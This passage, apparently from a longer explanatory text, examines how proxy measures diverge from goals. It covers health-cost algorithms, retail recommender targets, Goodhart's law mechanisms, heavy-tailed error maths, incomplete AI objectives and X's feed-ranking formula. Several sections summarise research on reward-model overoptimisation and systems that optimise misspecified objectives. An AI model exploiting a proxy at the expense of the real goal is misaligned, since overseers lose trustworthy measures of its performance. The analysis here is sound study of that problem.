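In real cases, it can be hard to tell a programming bug from a poor choice of measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system added up a claimant's pay over a rolling one-month period, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The program may have added the payments correctly, in which case the mistake was to treat all pay received within one period as a monthly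 wage.

### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach recommend that computer scientists borrow two tests from the social sciences. One is *reliability*, which is whether measuring the same thing twice gives similar answers. A New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a measure of teaching based on pupils' test results. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure was probably unreliable.

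*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the idea it is meant to capture. A reliable measure can lack it. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is consistent but wrong. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and one of their running examples is using income to measure a person's socioeconomic status.

| Aspect | Question | Income as a measure of standing |
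|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, chief executives come out above baristas |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole idea and nothing else? | No, it omits wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same idea? | Partly, since fuller measures include income |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other things? | Doubtful if it turned out to track gender perfectly |
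| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | Somewhat, such as what people buy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the idea? | Mostly, though rich students with low incomes tend to be healthy |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A rich student might get aid meant for the poor |

A measure can pass these checks to different degrees, and no single check is enough. Convergent validity can be especially misleading, since two measures may agree only because they share a flaw. For example, scores from COMPAS, the pretrial risk tool, would probably agree with those of any other tool that counts arrests as crimes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same checks to language models that grade other systems' output.

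### Medical costs in place of medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind. Its model used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs the next year. The health system in the study used the predicted cost as a score for medical need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th.

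The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

They compared Black and white patients who had the same score. The two groups cost about the same over the next year, with averages at the median score of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

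The model was therefore accurate about cost for both groups, but Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons why insured patients might still get less care, including transport, work, child care, discrimination by doctors and distrust of them. Spending on Black patients was lower for specialists and planned surgery, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

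In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, cost lacked discriminant validity as a measure of need, because it also measured access to care. The industry's usual checks were unlikely to reveal this. The Society of Actuaries, for example, judged the accuracy of ten of the most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

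| Target | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected, to 26.7%, and those patients accounted for more of the illness. The paper is better known for a larger figure, an increase from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients who qualify automatically. This increase came from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used health records from the year the model was supposed to forecast, which no hospital has in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide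 to what a new target can achieve.

Doctors corrected very little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

Even a hospital that wanted only to save money should have preferred to predict the cost of emergencies and hospital stays rather than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that choosing cost was reasonable on its face, but they point out that these programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and increase spending on things like primary care. Predicting illness is not ideal either, since the sickest patients are not always the ones who gain most from extra care.

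When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

These findings are dated. The patient records are more than ten years old, and in 2019 the manufacturer was already working with the researchers on a better target for a future version. Wang and colleagues still listed Optum's ImpactPro as a tool that predicts healthcare costs in 2023, but their source was the 2019 paper, so the entry is weak evidence of what the tool predicted in 2023.

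### Clicks, purchases and margin in a shop

An online shop can train its recommender on clicks, purchases, profit margin, returns or later satisfaction. Clicks are plentiful and available quickly, while evidence of satisfaction arrives late, if at all. But clicks don't reflect price. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022) observe in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* that a high price discourages people from buying an item but not from clicking on it.

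Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025), in *Clicks Versus Conversion*, tested three targets at Digitec Galaxus, a large Swiss online retailer. They trained the same kind of model, with the same inputs and amount of data, to predict clicks, additions to the basket or orders. For twelve days in 2025, the shop used the models to rank "similar items" for different groups of visitors, while another group saw items ranked by a simple measure of similarity. The model trained on orders slightly reduced clicks, but it increased the value of goods sold more than five times as much as the model trained on clicks did.

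This is good evidence that a shop should not train on clicks if it wants sales, but it doesn't show that optimising for clicks does harm. The click model didn't even increase clicks significantly, apparently because the simple ranking already captured most of what predicts them. *All-domain Moveline Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024), a paper on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, goes further and says that raising the click rate can often lower the share of clicks that end in a purchase.

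Purchases are also an imperfect target. People often click on one item and buy another, so the shop has to decide which recommendation deserves the credit. *Click A, Buy B* (2025) reports that a model designed to handle this improved a retailer's main business measure by 0.25% in a two-week test. Predicting purchases more accurately does not necessarily bring in more money. *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning Finding Optimal Product Displays on Alibaba* (2022) describes an experiment in which a method that predicted purchases less accurately than Alibaba's existing system earned significantly more revenue per visit. Unlike the existing system, the method modelled how customers substitute one product for another, which matters when a shop chooses a whole set of products to show.

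Sales value can also rise without more people finding something to buy. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a new ranking that raised sales per user by 4.15%. The average order value rose by 3.97%, while orders per user rose by only 0.17%, so almost all of the gain came from more expensive orders. A week of sales figures can't show whether shoppers found better products or spent more than they needed to.

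Margin, the price minus what the item costs the shop, is closer to what an owner wants, but it gives the shop a reason to push profitable items that suit the shopper less well. The evidence that this hurts shoppers overall is weak. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* analyses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a bestseller list with personalised rankings. Although the retailer's algorithm gave weight to profit, the study estimates that shoppers gained substantially. Another study, *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used a model of how people shop to compare rankings built for sales, for revenue and for consumers' benefit. Each was better than the existing ranking on all three measures, and the trade-offs between them were limited.

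Returns and reviews are better evidence of whether buyers were happy, but many unhappy buyers neither return the item nor leave a review. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, illustrates this with two eBay sellers who each have 99 positive comments and one negative, which makes both 99% positive. The first made 120 sales and the second 150, so positive comments cover about 83% of the first seller's sales and 66% of the second's. The economists Nosko and Tadelis proposed using these lower figures, reasoning that a buyer's silence is often a bad sign.

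### When a short-term target costs later sales

In a field test at Amazon, a target based on clicks helped at first and hurt later. Lahiri, Jumde and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search*, wanted software that chooses the layout of search results to favour products of the brand a shopper had searched for. They had to decide how much a brand match should count in each part of the page. One version based these weights on where people click, and another on how much a match in each place seemed to increase a shopper's spending over the following twelve weeks.

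| | Weights from clicks | Weights from later spending |
|---|---|---|
| Top, middle and bottom of the page | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.63, 0.37, 0 |
| Change in short-term revenue | +0.04% | +0.05% |
| Change in long-term revenue | −0.001% | +0.005% |

The changes were measured against a version that did not reward brand matches, in a month-long worldwide test. Using clicks gave some weight to matches at the bottom of the page, where they seemed to add nothing to later spending. The researchers report that every difference is statistically significant, but the long-term loss is only $1 in every $100,000. They define long-term revenue over twelve weeks, which is longer than the test, so the long-term figures may be partly estimates. The result shows that short-term and long-term effects can go in opposite directions, but it is not evidence of serious harm. Future spending is also only a proxy for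 satisfaction.

Most of the retail tests described here lasted between one and four weeks, and tests that short could be missing larger effects. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a theoretical model to explain why. A new recommender changes which users stay and which leave, so the mix of users keeps changing until arrivals and departures balance. Until then, test results are a biased estimate of the recommender's long-run performance.

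### Ranking by the buyer's welfare

Heymann and colleagues, who worked at the advertising company Criteo, propose a more direct solution. Let w be the most a shopper would pay for an item and p its price. Buying the item gives the shopper a surplus of w − p and the seller revenue of p. The total is

(w − p) + p = w

For each item, the recommender therefore multiplies w by the probability that the shopper will buy it, then puts the item with the highest result first. Nobody records w, so the system estimates it from past sales, including how shoppers reacted to prices.

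This requires the strong assumptions that the shopper wants one item, knows a limited set of options, and, apart from some random variation, rationally chooses the one with the largest surplus or buys nothing. The system must also work out which options the shopper knew about. A purchase that the shopper later regrets looks the same as a good one, so the proposal would not fix the two-item shop without data on regret.

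The formula also counts all the seller's revenue as a benefit, without subtracting the cost of supplying the item. The following example, with made-up prices, shows how much this can matter. It assumes the shopper is equally likely to buy either item.

| | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|
| Most the shopper would pay | £50 | £40 |
| Price | £45 | £20 |
| Cost to the shop | £40 | £5 |
| Shopper's surplus | £5 | £20 |
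| Shop's margin | £5 | £15 |
| Surplus plus revenue | £50 | £40 |
| Surplus plus margin | £10 | £35 |

Ranking by surplus plus revenue puts C first, although D is better for both the shopper and the shop. Heymann and colleagues mention that profit could replace revenue on the seller's side, and in this example that puts D first.

The proposal was tested only on simulated shoppers, because the true w cannot be observed in real data. In one simulation, ranking by welfare gave a total of 11.74 per shopper, with 6.78 going to the buyer. Ranking by revenue gave almost the same total, 11.43, but only 4.37 went to the buyer. A high total can hide a large shift from buyers to sellers, and a shop would still have to decide how much each side's gain should count.

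Sellers might also respond by raising prices. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* finds that ranking products by how much each consumer would benefit may lead pricing software to charge more, because cutting a price does less to improve a product's position. Heymann and colleagues held prices fixed in their simulations, so they could not detect this effect.

### Whether the complaint proves too much

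Critics usually judge a gap between target and goal by whether the error is systematic and who bears it. A gap alone is arguably not enough reason to reject a system, because every measure is imperfect, including exams, thermometers and doctors' judgement.

The mathematics partly supports this reply. A model trained on enough data learns roughly the average target among people with the same inputs. If T − G averages zero for every such group, the errors cancel out. If the average of T − G varies between groups, more data does not remove that variation.

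But a systematic error distorts a ranking only if it differs between the people being ranked. If everyone on a dating site added two centimetres to their height, ranking people by stated height would still put them in the right order. According to a study cited by Jacobs and Wallach, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so a ranking that mixed men and women would place some men too high. Similarly, the care programme would have chosen the same patients if everyone's costs had been $1,801 too low. It went wrong because the shortfall applied to Black patients and not to white patients.

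The reply overlooks that random errors can also do serious harm. They may cancel out across thousands of teachers, but that doesn't help the one who scores 6 out of 100 and might lose his job. Whether a noisy measure is acceptable depends on what people do with a single result and whether the person affected can ask to be measured again.

Whether anyone looks for an error depends partly on who it harms. A shop that trains on clicks loses sales, so it has a reason to test other targets, as Digitec Galaxus did. It has less reason to look for errors that harm only the customer, such as those that lead to a purchase the customer regrets but keeps. A hospital that overlooks sick patients may never find out, and the patients are unlikely to know that a score was involved.

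The objection is also weaker when a better measure is available. Obermeyer and colleagues improved the care programme by changing the target, without a new kind of data or model. Weiss and colleagues say that changing their target took a few lines of code. When nobody can find a better measure, the system should again be compared with whatever it would replace.

Finding a systematic error requires a second measure of the goal, and that measure may have the same error. Obermeyer and colleagues counted illnesses partly from diagnoses, which patients can get only by seeing a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the real difference in health was larger than the reported difference.

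## What hard optimisation does to an imperfect measure

The objection about wrong objectives holds only if the gap between a proxy and its goal widens as people optimise the proxy, as Goodhart's law suggests.

### Goodhart's remark and four mechanisms

In the 1970s several central banks set targets for the money supply, because it had been a useful guide to spending and prices. The relationship soon broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, recalls in an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018) that the oil shock and other upheavals could explain some of this, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, in what he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

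In the blunter version most people know, a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, credit Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular in 1997. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Donald Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart. Campbell warned that the more an indicator counts in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

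These statements cover several ways that optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

| Mechanism | Why proxy and goal come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | A basketball team drafts players on height alone |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie outside the range where the two went together | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
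| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal | A teacher changes pupils' grades |
| Adversarial | Other people, with aims of their own, react to the proxy | Officials pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019) and the others from Manheim and Garrabrant, who warn that the cobra story may not be true. A historian's work supports a similar story from Hanoi under French rule. As *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells it, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed more.

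*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right, since Goodhart was describing what happened when banks acted on an economy full of people who could react. The distinctions are still worth making, because some of these mechanisms only reduce the benefit of optimising a proxy, while others can turn that benefit into a loss.

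### Choosing the best of a thousand

The regressional mechanism is the simplest to calculate. Suppose a shop wants the best item for its front page. Each item has a true value to shoppers, V, but the shop sees only a score, S = V + E, where E is an error. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. V has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The shop picks the item with the highest score.

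| Items to choose from | Value of the best item | Value of the pick, error variance 1 | Value of the pick, error variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

The figures are averages over many repetitions. With 1,000 items and errors as widely spread as the values, the shop gets 2.29 when 3.24 was available. With much larger errors it gets 1.02, still much better than the 0 it would get by picking at random.

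A short formula lies behind the table. For an item with score s, the expected value is

E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, because value and error then have the same distribution and contribute equally to the score on average. An error with variance 9 behaves like the sum of nine independent errors with variance 1, so value is only one of ten equal contributors to the score. The top score out of 1,000 is then about 10.2, and value contributes a tenth of that on average, or about 1.02.

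The shop should still choose the item with the top score, though it will be disappointed if it takes that score at face value. Having more items to choose from also helps, however noisy the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula and points out that if this were the only mechanism, true quality would always rise with the proxy. In the paper's experiments on language models, true quality eventually fell, so another mechanism must have been involved.

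*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows the variances can shrink the scores accordingly. Shrinking changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, because shrinking every score by the same fraction keeps them in the same order. An item that scores 10 with an error variance of 9 has an expected value of 1, while one that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2, so the shop should pick the second. For the same reason, a sensible ranking doesn't put a product with a single five-star review above one with a thousand reviews averaging 4.8.

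### When a few errors are enormous

The previous result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. If value and error both have variance 1, a score of 8 is almost nine million times more likely to come from a value of 4 and an error of 4 than from a value of 0 and an error of 8. A very high score therefore nearly always includes a high value.

Other distributions have a *heavy tail*, which means the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Extreme errors are then common enough that a very high score most likely comes from a huge error and an ordinary value.

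Suppose the shop's scores are exactly right, except that a fault inflates the score of one item in a thousand at random. The faults are so large, and vary so much in size, that the item with the largest fault always ranks first, regardless of the item's value.

| Items to choose from | Chance that none has a fault | Expected value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.27 |
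| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

The shop gets a better result by choosing from 100 items than from ten, but when it chooses from 10,000, it just finds the scoring system's biggest fault and loses that gain. In a test with 100 items, the scoring system would have appeared to work very well.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for independent value and error. If the error has a heavy tail (by a slightly stricter definition than usual) and the value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value of whatever passes approaches the average before selection as the required score rises without limit. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

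The effect of optimisation depends both on how heavy the error's tail is and on how it compares with the value's tail. Value can be heavy-tailed too. A few songs, for instance, are vastly more popular than the rest, so an extreme score may well belong to a real hit. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the research, optimisation stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier in comparison.

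For optimisation to do worse than a random choice, the errors have to be related to the values. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which less valuable items tend to have larger errors. As the required score rises, the expected value falls towards the lowest possible. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected value to about a quarter. Surprisingly, the expected value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the relationship between errors and values can matter as much as how extreme the errors are. A feed could plausibly have this kind of relationship, since a false story can be more startling than a true one because its author was free to make it up.

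### Outside the usual range

The extremal mechanism can occur without random error. Suppose an app's users have so far received between one and three notifications a day, and the benefit of x notifications is 10x − x², so one, two and three notifications are worth 9, 16 and 21. A straight line that rises by 6 for each extra notification fits these figures quite well. An app that maximised the line's prediction would send as many notifications as it could. At twelve a day, the line predicts a benefit of about 75, but the true benefit is −24.

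Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as a common fault in machine learning, where a simple formula fits well within the range of the data and optimisation then pushes the system outside it. Alternatively, the relationship itself may change at some point, as that between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because weak optimisation may not reveal them.

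The causal mechanism depends on how somebody raises the proxy. If posts with many comments tend to be interesting, picking out existing posts with many comments would find interesting ones. Adding "comment YES below" to a dull post gets more comments without making it less dull. Manheim and Garrabrant give a milder case, in which pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another. Drilling them in test-taking may raise both scores while making each a poorer guide to the other. The pupils aren't necessarily worse off, but more drilling may help them less than the scores suggest.

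### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove the best-known theorem about harm from an incomplete objective. It concerns a person who values several attributes of the world and a system whose objective mentions only some of them. It rests on these assumptions:

1. More of any attribute is better for the person.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering one always makes room for more of another.
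3. The objective never changes, and the system pushes it as high as it can go.
4. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
5. At least one attribute missing from the objective can fall very low.

Formally, the fourth assumption is that for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The theorem then implies that for any level of utility, however low, the system will eventually leave the person below it, so long as an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes and however the system optimises them.

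Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the idea with a content recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality because the other two are harder to measure. The table shows this example starting from high diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might have.

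| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the optimisation raises utility, because revenue and engagement quality are low and giving up a little diversity increases them a lot. After the second row, the loss of diversity outweighs each further gain, and utility falls. The final step is the worst, raising the objective by only 0.14 while lowering utility by 1.86. Anyone who watched only the objective would miss this decline, because the objective rises at every step.

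The loss stops at 14.14 because resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. The theorem's second assumption rules out such a stopping point, which allows the results to become arbitrarily bad. It is also the most questionable assumption, because it means that once all the resources are in use, improving one attribute can't help another. A recommender that makes people happier, however, might also keep more of them as customers.

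The fourth assumption can fail when returns don't diminish. Suppose utility is revenue plus diversity, and the two can add up to at most 10. A system could keep trading diversity for revenue indefinitely, and utility would stay at 10. The fifth fails if something, such as a legal minimum, stops the missing attributes from falling further. The system may still push them down to that minimum, but the damage has a limit.

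The results are more hopeful without the third assumption. If the system must hold every missing attribute constant, each gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because someone has to know what the missing attributes are. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective to include the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the table, those are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should stop the system or change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement if the system changes the world slowly relative to how fast people can respond and doesn't waste resources. Without the second condition, the best choice under their worst-case analysis is to switch the system off immediately.

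### When creators respond to the ranking

So far, the platform has chosen among fixed items. On social media, people write posts partly to suit the ranking, so changing the ranking formula, as Facebook did in 2018, can also change what people post. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model this as a competition.

Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality and how much clickbait to put in it. In the simplest version, with q for quality and g for clickbait:

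- engagement = q + g
- benefit to the user = q − g/t + α
- cost to the creator = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance of clickbait, α is the benefit of a post made with no effort, and γ is the cost of clickbait, which is less than the cost of quality. The platform shows the user the most engaging post that would not leave them worse off than reading nothing, and its creator wins a prize of 1.

Suppose there are two creators, clickbait is free, and all users have t = 1 and α = 1. A creator who spends 0.5 on quality offers a benefit of 1.5 and can then add 1.5 units of clickbait before users would rather read nothing. Any creator who adds less gets less engagement and risks losing to one who adds more, so every creator uses as much clickbait as users will tolerate. Immorlica and colleagues' formulas give the following averages for the post users see.

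| Platform chooses by | Quality | Clickbait | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement gives creators a reason to invest in quality, but clickbait cancels all the benefit to users. Choosing posts at random gives creators no reason to try, yet users are still better off than under engagement ranking, even though the posts they see are made without effort. Ranking by quality is best for users, but a platform usually can't observe quality directly. In this model, the harm comes from what the platform ranks by, not from ranking itself.

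Choosing posts by engagement is worse for users than choosing at random whenever users are all alike and α is positive, even if clickbait takes some effort to produce. If α is zero or negative, a post made without effort is worth nothing to users, and they get no benefit under either method. In a version of the model about watch time, with two kinds of users who differ in tolerance, Immorlica and colleagues find that engagement beats random choice in some cases where the two kinds are fairly similar, and loses in some where they are far apart. Engagement can do better here partly because clickbait that leaves an impatient user with no benefit still gives a more tolerant user some.

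In the model, making clickbait more expensive lowers the quality of what users read when all users are alike, because creators still need clickbait to compete and have less left to spend on quality. Even a platform that wants only engagement can get more of it by ranking on quality instead. This can happen when there are many different kinds of users, so that each creator aims at a small group and invests little. When users are all alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

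Immorlica and colleagues also looked for evidence in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. The model predicts that posts with more clickbait tend to be of higher quality. They measured clickbait by how angry the author seemed and quality by the number of "favourites", and found weak correlations of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is poor support, because favourites are a form of engagement, and angry posts might get them without being good.

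A more important limitation is that users in the model never read a post that leaves them worse off than reading nothing. Real users often discover that a headline misled them only after clicking, so the harm could be greater than in the model. But each creator in the model also makes only one post, so nobody builds up a reputation that clickbait could damage.

### When optimising a proxy is safe

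When a score's errors are independent and normally distributed, selecting more strictly by that score keeps raising the average value of the items chosen, even though the correlation between score and value among the highest scorers shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case, and it means that the popular version of Goodhart's law is false if taken literally.

Light-tailed errors are therefore reassuring, as long as they are also unrelated to the goal. For example, suppose values have variance 1 as before, but only items with values between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with a standard deviation of 2. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of value. Yet as selection gets stricter, the winner is nearly always a mediocre item with a large positive error, and its expected value approaches 1 instead of growing. Kwa and colleagues found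 that the scores of two models trained to imitate human ratings looked mostly light-tailed, but the researchers thought the errors were probably not independent of quality.

Limiting the optimisation also helps. The shop with faulty scores did best with about a hundred items, and the recommender did best halfway through. This fits Zinkevich's experience that the numbers engineers care about tend to rise together early in a project. Because the proxy keeps rising, someone has to measure the goal separately from time to time to know when to stop, for example by asking a sample of users. Where people know what scores are plausible, they can also set a cap. True values above 5 occur about once in 3.5 million items, so the shop could discard every score above 5 and lose almost no accurate ones.

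Revising the proxy is the most practical remedy for missing attributes, and companies revise their objectives anyway. It works less well against people who adapt, because each new formula gives creators something new to exploit. The proof that revision leads to steady improvement does not cover this case.

A social media feed meets these conditions only in part. Its owners can measure satisfaction separately and change the ranking, but creators respond to whatever ranking they choose. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that a recommender changes the behaviour it learns from, and that this feedback might give its errors heavy tails. The mathematics can't settle whether it does. Data from real feeds are needed to establish whether engagement ranking has passed the point where more engagement makes users worse off.

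## How a social media feed is ranked

Whether a feed has pushed engagement too far depends partly on what its software maximises. Most large platforms keep the details secret. The best-documented exception is X, formerly Twitter, which released part of its ranking code in 2023 and much more in 2026. Its default feed, For You, is the main example here.

### From millions of posts to a screenful

*Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes the company's three-stage outline of the process. The software fetches candidate posts, ranks them with a machine learning model, and filters out unsuitable ones, such as posts from accounts the user has blocked. The documentation that X (2026) released with its newer code divides the process into more stages.

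The software first gathers candidate posts from two main sources. A program called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Another, called Phoenix, searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then looks for posts whose lists are similar to the user's. It measures similarity by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

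Suppose each list had only two numbers, the first for football and the second for cooking. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and a match report at (0.8, 0.2) would give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) would give 0.18. The real lists are much longer (even X's small demonstration model uses 256 numbers), and because training sets the numbers, they don't have such clear meanings. According to codepointer's *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, this stage reduces millions of posts to thousands.

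Next, the software drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has muted, and posts containing muted words.

Phoenix then estimates a separate probability for each action the user might take on each remaining post. This part of Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it relies heavily on the user's past likes, replies and other actions. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen actions. Eleven suggest interest, such as liking, replying or expanding a photo, and four suggest annoyance: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The list has since grown. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

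The software multiplies each of these predictions by a weight and adds up the results to give each post a score. It then adjusts the scores, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, and selects the top 50 posts.

A second round of filtering removes posts that X has labelled as spam, violent or otherwise unsuitable, and about 35 posts reach the user. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow face 26 extra checks, because X can accept wrongly removing more recommendations than posts the user asked for. Advertising software may then reorder the posts again so that adverts appear only beside content that advertisers will tolerate.

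Finally, the system records what the user does. Each post shown can become a row of training data, with a column for each action indicating whether the user took it. When engineers retrain the model on these rows, its predictions change, which changes the next feed.

Users can't react to posts they never see, so a good post by an unknown author might never get the likes that would lead the model to recommend it. X partly compensates by occasionally picking a post that has fewer than 1,000 views and whose author has fewer than 1,000 followers, and moving it up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

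### The weighted sum

For a user u and a post p, the basic score is

score(u, p) = Σ wₐ × P(a | u, p)

The sum runs over every action a that the model predicts. P(a | u, p) is the predicted probability that user u will take action a after seeing post p, and wₐ is the weight of that action.

Suppose only two actions count, a like with a weight of 1 and a long comment with a weight of 30. The software has to choose between a holiday photo and an argument about parking.

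| | Post A, the photo | Post B, the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a long comment | 1% | 4% |
| Points from likes | 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Points from comments | 30 × 0.01 = 0.30 | 30 × 0.04 = 1.20 |
| Score | 0.50 | 1.25 |

The argument ranks well above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. The formula scores a furious comment the same as a grateful one.

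To find the weight at which the order changes, let w be the weight of a comment. The posts tie when

0.20 + 0.01w = 0.05 + 0.04w

which gives w = 5. With any lower weight, the photo comes first. The predictions are the same either way, so in this case a more accurate model would not help. Only the ratio between the weights matters, because doubling all of them doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.

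Negative weights can also reverse the result. Suppose pressing "not interested" has a weight of −100, and the user would never press it on the photo. The argument then ranks below the photo if the user has more than a 0.75% chance of pressing the button on the argument, since 100 × 0.0075 equals the argument's lead of 0.75. But this accounts only for annoyance that people express. Someone who joins the argument and later regrets it has still written a long comment, and may never press the button.

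### What the model learns and what people choose

Training determines the probabilities, but X's engineers choose the weights, which are fixed numbers in a configuration file. The training data alone can't supply the weights because it doesn't record how much a comment is worth compared with a like. A company could test several sets of weights and keep the one that brings users back most often, but someone would still have to choose that as the goal.

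X states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This is a claim mainly about the model's inputs, which engineers used to design by hand. Many hand-set numbers still act on the scores after the model has finished. If k posts by the same author already rank higher, the software multiplies the next one's score by

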